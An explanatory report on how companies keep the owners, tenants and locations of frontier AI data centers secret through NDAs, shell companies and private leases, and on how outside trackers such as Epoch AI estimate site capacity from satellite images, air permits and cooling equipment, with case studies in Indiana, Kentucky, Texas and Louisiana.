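# Siting secrecy and what outsiders can know about where frontier AI compute is built

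## What is there to know about an AI data center, and who holds the facts?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses and runs large computer systems. Frontier AI data centers are the largest of those that house chips made for artificial intelligence (AI), and companies use them to train and run the most capable AI models. The biggest have enough electrical capacity for a city the size of San Diego and cost more than $30 billion each. No complete public record lists their locations, their sizes or the companies that use them. Companies often plan these sites under nondisclosure agreements and through subsidiaries, so a county council may vote on a project without a company's name attached. *Siting secrecy* is the withholding of a data center's owner, tenant, location or capacity during planning, approval or construction.

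Few of these facts are secret from everyone. A zoning office knows the acreage, an air regulator knows the generators, and the company that rents the chips knows what it computes on them. Outsiders have trouble because each of these parties knows different facts, and they sometimes use the same word for different things.

### What stands on the site

Some companies run a data center for their own use. Others rent space in a colocation center, where a third party owns and runs the building, or rent computing from a cloud company. The Congressional Research Service report *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* gives the industry's usual threshold for a "hyperscale" facility as at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and more than 100 megawatts (MW) of power, roughly what 80,000 US homes consume. Companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft,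 are called hyperscalers. The biggest AI sites have about ten times the 100 MW threshold.

The computing happens on specialized chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or a cloud company's own designs, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips sit in servers, which are stacked in tall racks that fill the data halls. Epoch AI, a research group, runs a public tracker, which is a database of data centers that outsiders compile from public or purchased evidence. According to the group's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters high and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

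Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and much of the site is there to remove it. In most modern AI data centers, a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the halls. Outside, chillers or cooling towers with large fans release it into the air. Rows of diesel generators stand beside the buildings in case the main supply fails, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Some sites also have behind-the-meter power, which is generated at or beside the site, usually by gas turbines, rather than drawn from the public grid. Amazon, however, cools its large Indiana campus mostly with outside air, which leaves less equipment for a satellite to photograph.

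### Why people measure computing in megawatts

Outsiders can't count the chips inside a data center. But manufacturers publish how much power each type of chip draws and how fast it runs, so outsiders can use the electricity available to a building to estimate the maximum number of chips that can run there. Power also leaves evidence that chips do not, in generator permits, utility contracts and cooling equipment. For these reasons, people in the field usually give the size of an AI data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW.

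A data center's power capacity can mean either its IT power or its facility power. *IT power* is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment (servers, networking and storage). *Facility power* is IT power plus whatever the site needs for cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) as facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Engineers more often quote plain PUE, the same ratio calculated from the energy a site used over some period. It tends to be a little lower than peak PUE because cooling systems work hardest on the hottest days. The unit for computing capacity is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 can perform about two thousand trillion such operations a second.

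For example, Epoch AI puts the first two buildings of Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. That is a peak PUE of about 1.4 (288 divided by 206), so every 10 MW of computing equipment needs another 4 MW to keep it running. The buildings' computing capacity is about 255,000 H100e, supplied by roughly 100,000 newer Nvidia chips that are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

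All these figures describe capacity, which sites seldom use in full. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Public announcements add to the confusion by mixing IT power and facility power. Vantage, which is building another Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates the same campus's facility power at about 2 GW, allowing for hot Texas summers. A reader who saw the two figures in separate news stories could easily conclude that the project had grown.

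The amount of computing per megawatt also depends on the chip. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first among known AI data centers by IT power, at 1,037 MW, but only third by computing capacity, at 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100e). On these estimates, New Carlisle needs about 50% more power than Colossus 2 for the same peak speed. Power is therefore a fairly good guide to a site's scale, but working out its computing capacity also requires knowing or guessing the chip.

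### The facts and their holders

An outsider might want any of nine facts about a site:

- where it is
- how much capacity is running now
- how much more the company plans
- what type of chips it holds, and how many
- who owns the buildings
- who owns the chips
- who leases the site
- whose models run there
- what the chips are computing, for instance whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions

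News coverage often fails to distinguish present capacity from planned capacity, and the gap can be large. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the campus at 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026 and a projected 1,925 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity will more than double over the same period because it expects newer chips in the later buildings.

Questions about the companies involved need consistent terms. A site's *developer* builds it, while an *AI developer*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, makes models. *Owner* can refer to the buildings or the chips, so each use must specify which. The *operator* runs the site, the *tenant* leases it, and the *user* is the company whose models run on the chips. One company can fill all of these roles, or several can divide them.

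| Holder | What it normally knows | What it often has no reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building offices | Parcels, acreage, stated land use, building plans, the applicant's name (which may be a shell company's) | Chips, user |
| Air regulator | Address, permit holder, number and size of generators or turbines, including planned ones | Chips, user |
| Electric utility | Power requested, start date and length of the contract | Chip type, what the chips compute |
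| Grid operator | Expected new demand in its region | Which AI developer the demand serves |
| Tax authority | Promised investment and jobs, value of buildings and equipment | Computing capacity, user |
| Chip seller | Type and number of chips sold, and the buyer | Where the buyer finally installs them |
| Cloud company | Chips installed at each site, and which customers rent them | Details of a customer's work |
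| AI developer | What it trains and runs, and on how much capacity | Who else uses the same site |

The public offices, grouped near the top of the table, hold mostly facts about land and electricity. Private companies know which chips a site contains and who uses it, and they choose what to publish. Even total chip sales are partly guesswork. Exact numbers are often unavailable, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's tracker lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it labels each name as confident, likely or speculative.

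No federal statistical office collects the facts about AI data centers in one place. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the US Energy Information Administration piloted a survey of data centers' energy use, it approached 50 facilities and got 9 usable responses.

### Whose data center is New Carlisle?

The New Carlisle campus is a good test case for this question because the AI developer whose models run there does not own it.

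When the St. Joseph County Council rezoned almost 640 acres of farmland, its agenda described "a new business-tech campus", and the company linked to the land was Razor5, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land into data center campus*. Razor5 was a shell company. By April 2024, the tax-abatement documents added two parcels, a projected investment of $11 billion and 400 jobs, according to local radio station WVPE's *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say*, but the applicant was still Razor5. Hometown News Now's *Amazon gets final boost from tax abatement* describes two separate tax breaks that the county granted Amazon once the company had come forward. One halves its property tax on the buildings for 10 years, and the other exempts 85% of its servers and equipment for 35 years. To apply the second, somebody has to value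 the computers separately from the buildings, and that valuation is probably the closest any local office gets to information about the chips.

According to the air permit attached to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025), Amazon Data Services, Inc. "owns and operates" a data center at 55001 Larrison Boulevard. The department approved 234 main backup generators of 2,750 kilowatts each, about 644 MW in total, and listed the smaller generators and diesel tanks. Its summary of the site doesn't mention AI chips or who would use them. WVPE (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department told Amazon that two generators near New Carlisle were rated at 1,600 kilowatts when it had approved 1,500. But the department has no reason to ask what the computers are for, and it has no say over land use. In its *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026),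 on a second Amazon permit at another New Carlisle address, the department tells residents to take questions about zoning and noise to local government.

Amazon told the local television station ABC57, for *The Real Story*, that it had applied for 911 generators across two New Carlisle campuses. The January 2025 permit covers 248 of them, including the small ones, so anyone adding up capacity from that first permit without the second would have missed most of the site.

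Utilities also hold facts about a data center. The City of South Bend negotiated a wastewater agreement with Amazon Data Services for the new buildings. Indiana Michigan Power, the electric utility, settled with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2024 on terms for very large customers, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024). Utility Dive reported that those terms require long-term financial commitments, so the utility needs a firm idea of how much power each customer will want and for how long. The public sees only part of this information. In the same case, Benjamin Inskeep, who testified on the risks that customers above 150 MW create, had to file some of the utility's answers in a separate attachment marked "Highly Confidential".

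Amazon identified Anthropic as a user of Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, when it announced that the cluster was in use. It said that Anthropic's work with its Claude models there included both training and inference (running finished models), and that St. Joseph County was one of several sites. Amazon did not say how much of each site Anthropic uses.

So in early 2024 the county's papers pointed to Razor5. The buildings belong to Amazon Data Services, the chips to Amazon, and the models to Anthropic. Each of these is a correct answer to "whose data center is it?", and Epoch AI puts both Anthropic and Amazon in the name of its entry. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon at New Carlisle and does not lease the buildings, so strictly it is not a tenant there. It will be a tenant in Kentucky, where it signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease, according to WDRB's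 *Kentucky lands $19B AI data campus deal with Anthropic*.

At Abilene the roles are divided among more companies. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, its chief executive told Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. The developer is Crusoe, an infrastructure company, and Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital and with Primary Digital Infrastructure to finance the eight buildings. According to Baxtel, a data center directory, Crusoe leases the buildings to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Oracle is therefore both the tenant and the chip owner. Epoch AI's tracker lists Oracle as the "owner" of Abilene because it uses the word for the chip owner, but in an air permit like the one at New Carlisle, "owner" would mean the company that owns the facility. "Operator"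 is also ambiguous, since Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives that role to Crusoe, which runs the buildings, while Oracle runs the machines inside them. Even "Abilene" can refer to buildings with different tenants, because Microsoft leased the two additional buildings from Crusoe after Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in March 2026.

A government that wants to set rules for training the most capable models needs to know which chips a data center has and who uses them, because the company on the permit may not be the one doing the training. A researcher who wants to estimate how large the next training runs can be needs dated figures for computing capacity that separate what is running from what is only planned. The planned figure may matter most to a resident, because in some regions a forecast of AI demand can raise household electricity bills before anyone has built a data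 center, as the think tank ITIF explained in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026).

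## What does siting secrecy hide, from whom, and for how long?

A company planning a large data center can often keep its name and the site's location from the public for months, and occasionally for years, but it can't easily hide the construction. By the time a very large site is running, outsiders usually know where it is and roughly how big it is, but they often don't know who leases it, whose models run there or how many chips it holds.

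### How a name drops out of the record

In data center deals, landowners and local officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts to keep certain information confidential, in exchange for some details of the plan. Amazon's cloud division signed one with Pima County, Arizona, in March 2023 that covered even the existence of their talks, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). The county could reveal the talks only with Amazon's written consent or where public-records law required it. The contract's file name gives an end date of March 2028, five years after the signing.

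The exception for public-records law often yields little. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, found that many NDAs commit the local government to release as little as the law allows and to notify the company first, so that the company has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". In Georgia, a reporter obtained a development agreement with the Douglasville-Douglas County water authority with even the company's name blacked out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026). Boondoggle's *REVEALED* reports that a local group in Frederick County, Maryland, had to win a court case before the county handed over its communications with Amazon.

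NDAs stop people from talking, and code names and subsidiaries let officials write agendas, applications and tax agreements without using the company's real name. Amazon's plan in Pima County was called "Project Blue". In Piqua, Ohio, the city signed an NDA with a company called J5 LLC and approved a tax abatement while residents still didn't know who owned the company. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through a Nevada corporate filing, which listed J5's address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters.

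Companies also use subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, such as keeping one building's debts separate from another's. A subsidiary hides its parent company's name only until someone publishes the link between them.

These methods are older than the AI boom. WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* describes an internal Amazon document that lists data centers run through a little-known subsidiary, VaData, and others inside buildings owned by different companies. At one of them, Amazon used the name "Vandalay Industries" on badges and in letters to the building manager. The document dated from late 2015 and gave the addresses of more than one hundred data centers, according to UCI Libraries. The list stayed private for about three years, until WikiLeaks published the leaked document in October 2018.

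### Mason County and the NBC News investigation

NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states, using public records and interviews. In a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. NBC doesn't explain how it chose the proposals, so "a majority" is not a national rate. There is a firmer figure for Virginia, where a study led by Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers. Bonds thinks the true number is probably higher, because some localities may not class an NDA as a public record that they have to keep or release.

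The secrecy also affected people inside government. Five elected officials told NBC that they could not share information with their constituents. Matt Heinz, a member of Pima County's governing board, said he didn't know the NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it. The city of Tucson would have supplied the project's water and power, but its leaders heard about the project late because the county could not tell them. Arizona Luminaria, a local news outlet, identified the company as Amazon in July 2025, more than two years after the county signed the NDA. According to an environmental group, planning in Farmington, Minnesota, had gone on for six months before residents learned that the project was a data center.

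Mason County, in rural northeastern Kentucky, is the investigation's most detailed case. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for a 250-acre farm. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name the company or himself. If Grosser signed an NDA, he would get limited information about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the buyer's name. He refused. Of the 20 landowners who received offers, 18 signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead.

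Five months after Grosser turned the men down, officials said at a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data center. A resident and NBC News each requested records about the project, and both lost their appeals. Kentucky law exempts records about where a business may locate if the business has not yet made its interest public. That exemption would have applied even if no official had signed an NDA.

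A July filing from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the load of the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Anyone who found the filing could have learned the type of project, its approximate size and its target date while the county was still refusing to release its own records. NBC did not establish the buyer's name.

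Companies and officials give several reasons for this secrecy. While a developer is still comparing sites, an NDA keeps competing towns from learning which properties it is considering. Stacie McDonald, who handles communications for developers, said at a conference that it also protects the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). A buyer who needs many adjoining farms also benefits from secrecy, because the last owner to sell could demand far more if they knew the buyer was a very rich company. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that developers also want to avoid breaking insider trading rules. News of a multibillion-dollar project can move a share price, so anyone who hears of it early could profit. For sites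 already in use, companies cite physical security. Local officials have their own reason to sign. The Mason County attorney said an NDA was the only way for them to learn the company's plans at all. These arguments are reasonable during negotiations, but apart from security and trade secrets, most of them lose force once the company owns the land and has its permits.

### Delta Forge 1, from announcement to opening

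Applied Digital, a Dallas data center developer, announced a campus called Delta Forge 1 without giving its location. More facts about the project came out later, in stages.

Outsiders can see little while a developer is assembling land. Sellers know that someone is buying, and a few officials may know more. In Mason County the contracts depended on the project going ahead, so a search of county deeds would not yet have shown a new owner.

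Applied Digital (2026) released the first public facts about Delta Forge 1 on January 22, when it announced that it had broken ground. The campus would have 430 MW of total utility power for up to 300 MW of IT power, a ratio of about 1.4. Its two buildings, on more than 500 acres, would start operating in mid-2027. The company gave the location only as "a strategic southern U.S. market" and said it was still in talks with the customer, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade credit rating. Data Center International reported in the headline of *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus* that the company was keeping the location confidential. At this point, outsiders knew the developer and the capacity but not which state the campus was in.

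The local press closed that gap about two months later. In March a Baton Rouge business publication reported Applied Digital's plans, and the director of a nearby industrial airpark told it about the talks with a hyperscaler, according to Business Report's *It's official*. The official announcement followed in May. Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* places the site at Boyce, in Rapides Parish, and names the electric utility, Cleco, and the state tax exemption the company will use. Baxtel's directory entry, *Applied Digital*, now also gives the road, Highway 121.

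The location is therefore no longer secret, although the published acreages still differ. Applied Digital first said the site was more than 500 acres, the state said about 300, and Baxtel lists a 670-acre lot. The state's figure may cover only the first two buildings.

In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, Applied Digital says that two subsidiaries, APLD AEX-01 LLC and APLD AEX-02 LLC, signed leases for all 300 MW in April. Investors can learn from the report that the leases last about 15 years and are worth about $7.5 billion, but not who the tenant is. The company describes the tenant only as a "U.S.-based investment-grade hyperscaler". The state's announcement a month later didn't name the tenant either.

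Applied Digital does the same at most of its other sites. It has leased out 1,410 MW of IT power across five campuses and names the tenant for only 400 MW. One part of its annual report puts Delta Forge 2 in "our southern region" and Polaris Forge 3 in the "northern United States region". Another part says that the company's Polaris Forge and Delta Forge data centers are in North Dakota and Louisiana, so Delta Forge 2 is almost certainly in Louisiana and Polaris Forge 3 in North Dakota. The report also says that the tenant at Delta Forge 1 has leased Polaris Forge 3, so anyone who identifies the tenant at one campus will know the tenant at the other.

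Delta Forge 1 won't open until 2027, but Polaris Forge 1, in Ellendale, North Dakota, shows what the public can learn after a site opens. Its first building, with about 100 MW of IT power, started operating in October 2025. Applied Digital names CoreWeave as the tenant and gives the capacity of each building. But CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents its chips to others, so the public can't tell from its name whose models run there. The lease terms in the annual report also don't include a chip count.

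### Three causes of ignorance

In Mason County, people deliberately concealed the buyer's name, but scattered records were the reason a request for 2.2 GW of power could sit in a utility filing while residents were asking what the project was. The county held the land contracts, the power cooperative held the load figure, and no office had the job of putting them together. Records were also scattered in Piqua, where the clue to the owner was in Nevada, and people have no reason to search another state's records unless they already suspect a connection.

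Some facts are missing because nobody collects them. In *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) says he tried to compare the number of data centers built in 2025 with earlier years and gave up. The federal government does not treat "data center" as a regulatory category, so it has no settled definition for counting them, and published national counts disagree. Yglesias gives the example of two NTT data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coatings business between them. They count as two data centers, even though they are closer together than some buildings on Amazon's single New Carlisle campus.

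Siting secrecy keeps information from competitors as well as residents. Someone who works on data center deals for a major technology company told Yglesias that companies treat some of the relevant information as trade secrets. That person's team knows only approximately what its competitors are building and wants them to be equally uncertain about its own plans. This is one anonymous source, but a deal team has far more money and better contacts than a county newspaper. If even that team can't find out exactly what competitors are building, lack of effort can't be the only reason the public doesn't know.

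Secrecy about a site can continue long after construction. Amazon's Northern Virginia cluster, US-East-1, is well known in the industry, but Amazon, citing security, won't give the exact addresses or say which facilities it uses. The area has so many data centers that a passerby can't tell whose computers are inside a given building.

### If every agreement were lifted

In 2026 several companies began to give up NDAs with governments. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using them for new data centers and was ending its active ones worldwide (McIntyre, *Secret's Out*, 2026). Amazon said on October 2 that it no longer used them with government agencies on data center projects (WSOC TV, *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies*, 2026). Google and OpenAI made similar promises by November, although OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

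The pledges have gaps. Novaknown notes that Amazon has not said whether it has released agencies from NDAs they had already signed, and Saxena points out that the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. At OpenAI's project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state development agency remain in force. Even so, the basic facts about the site are public. Lockwood's *ai datacenters* lists its builders, its user, its size (672 acres) and its planned capacity (902 MW across four buildings).

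If every such agreement disappeared, including those of contractors, residents would gain the most, because they would learn the company's name while they could still influence the decision. Researchers who study AI computing would gain less, because many of the facts they want are in private leases and cloud contracts, which agreements with local governments don't affect. The table gives rough estimates, based on the cases above, of what would change if governments' NDAs ended and what would change if the private contracts also became public.

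| Fact | Without NDAs with governments | With private leases and cloud contracts public too |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Public months earlier, where state law allows | No further change |
| Owner of the buildings | Public months earlier | No further change |
| Planned capacity | Public earlier, but still spread over several offices | Firmer figures and dates |
| Capacity running now | Little change | Better, though leases give expected dates and not actual use |
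| Tenant | Public where officials know it | Public |
| Owner of the chips | Little change | Usually public |
| User | Little change | Public in outline |
| Type and number of chips | Little change | Partly public, depending on the contract |
| What the chips compute | No change | Little change |

A lease may keep a tenant's name secret even when the site's location and size are public. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is building a campus called Beacon Point in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. By July 2026 the public knew its 525 acres, its gigawatt of utility capacity, its two leases of 352 MW each and their combined value of $19.6 billion. Hut 8's filings described the tenant only as an unnamed hyperscaler. The Financial Times then identified it as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas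 data centre*. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Hut 8 did not respond to requests for comment. The Next Web suspects that the lease requires the secrecy. If so, ending NDAs with officials would not have revealed the name. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so identifying it as the tenant does not establish whose models will run there.

Data center space is even harder to trace when a company rents it inside someone else's building. Amazon has more than 900 data center facilities in over 50 countries, according to documents that Bloomberg and the investigative website SourceMaterial reviewed for *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy* (Bloomberg, 2025). Baxtel's count is 449, according to the Daily Herald, which reports that researchers consider it impossible to track all of Amazon's facilities because its agreements with landlords are generally private. The two totals may not cover the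 same things, and many of the missing facilities are probably too small to matter for training the most capable models.

Larger sites are harder to keep secret. A company can rent a hall in an existing building without outsiders noticing, but a gigawatt campus needs hundreds of acres, a large grid connection and a construction workforce. Louisiana expects more than 1,000 construction jobs at Delta Forge 1. "All the workers working out there tell the whole town," McDonald said at the conference, calling such a project the "worst kept secret ever". The location of a campus this size is therefore likely to stay secret only until soon after construction starts.

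No comparable event reveals the tenant, the user or the chips, and even the construction workers may not know them. The tenant at Delta Forge 1 could stay unnamed for much of its 15-year lease, unless it identifies itself or someone leaks the name. It could also replace its chips with faster ones during that time without changing the buildings in a way a neighbor would notice.

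## How do trackers find a site and estimate its computing capacity?

Trackers can't see the chips, so they infer computing capacity from the machinery that powers and cools them. After finding a site, they count its cooling units, estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, and work out how many chips of a likely type that much power could run. When a permit or company statement gives a firm number, they use it instead of an estimate.

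### Who compiles the databases

Epoch AI launched its open database of frontier data centers in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Its older list of chip clusters had relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports, which the new database checks against satellite images and permits. By late November 2026 the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a chip owner or an operator. It adds a planned site only after construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its projections seldom reach more than two or three years ahead.

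SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, sells a *Datacenter Industry Model* that covers more than 6,000 facilities, with figures from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. Its analysts use property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images, which they read faster with computer vision. The customers are hyperscalers, equipment makers and investors, who get an Excel workbook with quarterly updates. SemiAnalysis advertises details that open trackers mostly lack, such as how OpenAI's and Anthropic's power divides between training and inference in each building. Because only customers see the workbook, nobody else can judge how much of that detail comes from direct evidence and how much is inferred.

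Data Center Map is a directory that mainly serves people who want to rent space, and operators write and update many of the listings themselves as advertising. According to its *About our Data*, 5,010 of its 13,525 listings give a figure for power. When the Abilene campus was still under construction, the directory's listing for it, *Stargate Site 1*, gave its fully built power as 200 MW and had no data on the buildings. Epoch AI now puts the campus at 824 MW of IT power.

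Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* is a free map of US data centers. The laboratory took the locations from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, and added the county and floor area. The atlas is intended for people who plan electricity and water supplies. The laboratory's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) describes another feature for them, a projection of where new hyperscale sites are likely to go. Someone interested in AI computing can use the atlas to find a site, but it has no figures for power or chips, so they would have to estimate the site's capacity by other means.

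Of these organizations, Epoch AI publishes the most about its method. This includes a spreadsheet of calculations for every site, so readers can follow its estimates from the satellite image to the chip count.

### Finding Amazon in Madison County

Trackers usually start with text. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. It has also found some by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

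The researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, and then read that some were in Madison County. They searched Google Earth images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could have been data centers. Amazon builds many of its data centers to a standard design, and the buildings looked the same as one the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

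Amazon has described breaking ground on a campus in Madison County. Trackers added the exact location, the number of buildings and a dated construction history. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* places the campus in Canton and dates the first land clearing to October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that five buildings were running by June 2025, because their roofs had been finished for five months and their generators were in place. Its *Amazon Ridgeland* covers a second site in the same county, where four buildings looked ready because the shells, backup generators and most of the landscaping were complete.

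Epoch AI puts the Canton site at 284 MW of IT power and the Ridgeland site at 228 MW. Both figures come to about 57 MW per building, as does the 683 MW it projects for Canton once 12 buildings are running. In effect, Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity by counting roofs and multiplying by its figure for Amazon's standard building. This is quick, but any error in the 57 MW figure will affect the estimate for every site where Epoch AI uses it.

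The Mississippi search worked because the researchers knew the county and what an Amazon building looks like. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long studied nuclear sites from satellite images, warns that even a huge data center may look too generic for an analyst to pick out without knowing its location. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the federation describes automated searching of whole regions as still mostly an idea, partly because nobody has a reliable way to separate data centers from other industrial buildings. When Epoch AI can't find a site by eye, it uses AI tools to look for a document with a more exact address.

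### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, since both are very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Analysts tell them apart by what is around the building. A warehouse has trucks and loading bays along its sides, while a modern AI data center usually has cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Seeing all three together is much stronger evidence than seeing any one of them.

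The table combines descriptions of each feature from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and new buildings | Bare soil, then large rectangles | About 10 m | Any large construction project |
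| Substation | Gray slab with transformers, metal frames and cables | About 50 cm | May serve a neighbor, or stand indoors, as some do in China and the UAE |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in regular rows beside the halls, without fans | About 50 cm | Storage containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | About 50 cm | Other cooling equipment with large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or finer | Generators, if the image is too coarse to show the fans |

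The coarsest images, from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, are free. The satellites photograph the same places often, at a resolution of about 10 meters, and Epoch AI uses the images to estimate when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting fans requires commercial images, which cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A recent sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars, so trackers buy few of them, and the Abilene entry has five.

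Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may show from the foundations where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a rough idea of how many racks the hall will hold. Later satellite images show only the outside. Epoch AI sometimes also uses drones, whose video and thermal images help it identify the equipment and judge whether a building is running.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that overhead images can't show the chips, but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because trackers get the size of the cooling plant from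 images but need other evidence for the chips.

### What permits reveal

Some of that evidence is in local government files. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center with diesel backup normally needs an air permit. The permit lists the generators and their sizes, as Amazon's does for New Carlisle, and the documents often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Permits are especially useful for later stages of a campus that haven't been built yet, where satellite images may show only grass.

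Adding up the generators' capacity gives a first estimate of the load. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak, in which case the total is close to the peak load. But some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run, unlike a hospital's records system, can stop and resume from a saved copy. The total understates the load at these sites. It can also overstate the load if the operator keeps spare generators, or if the company cuts back its plans after getting the permit.

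Gas turbines need air permits too, and these permits are just as easy to misread. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and Texas approved it six days later. Anyone watching the state's permits could have learned early that Crusoe was planning a large project there. But taking 360 MW as the size of the data center would have understated it by a factor of more than three, because the eight buildings need about 1.2 GW of facility power and the campus draws on the grid as well as the turbines.

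Other filings give dates and names. A Texas building filing listed December 24, 2025, as the expected completion date for four data hall spaces at Abilene, and Epoch AI uses that date for the start of the second building because satellite images are consistent with it. Epoch AI also found a tax abatement agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has reported large new loads, many of them data centers. How much a researcher can find depends heavily on the location, because only some local governments put their permits online. The rules vary even more outside the United States.

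### From fans to megawatts

A data center's cooling equipment must be able to remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that uses features visible in an image to predict how much heat a unit can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, the main clue is the number of fans. Epoch AI uses a different model for cooling towers, and mistaking one kind of cooler for another once produced an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building.

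Two formulas turn cooling into power:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. Because of this extra heat, a site's total cooling capacity should be somewhat larger than its IT power. For instance, a site with 110 MW of cooling and a cooling overhead of 1.1 would have 100 MW of IT power.

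For the second formula, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. At those values, 100 MW of computing would need 120 MW at a typical Google site and 140 MW at a site like Abilene. Hyperscalers get the lower figure because their sites tend to be efficient. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, although their peak PUE will be somewhat higher.

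Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, can be used to check the first step. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses those measurements to predict 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower.

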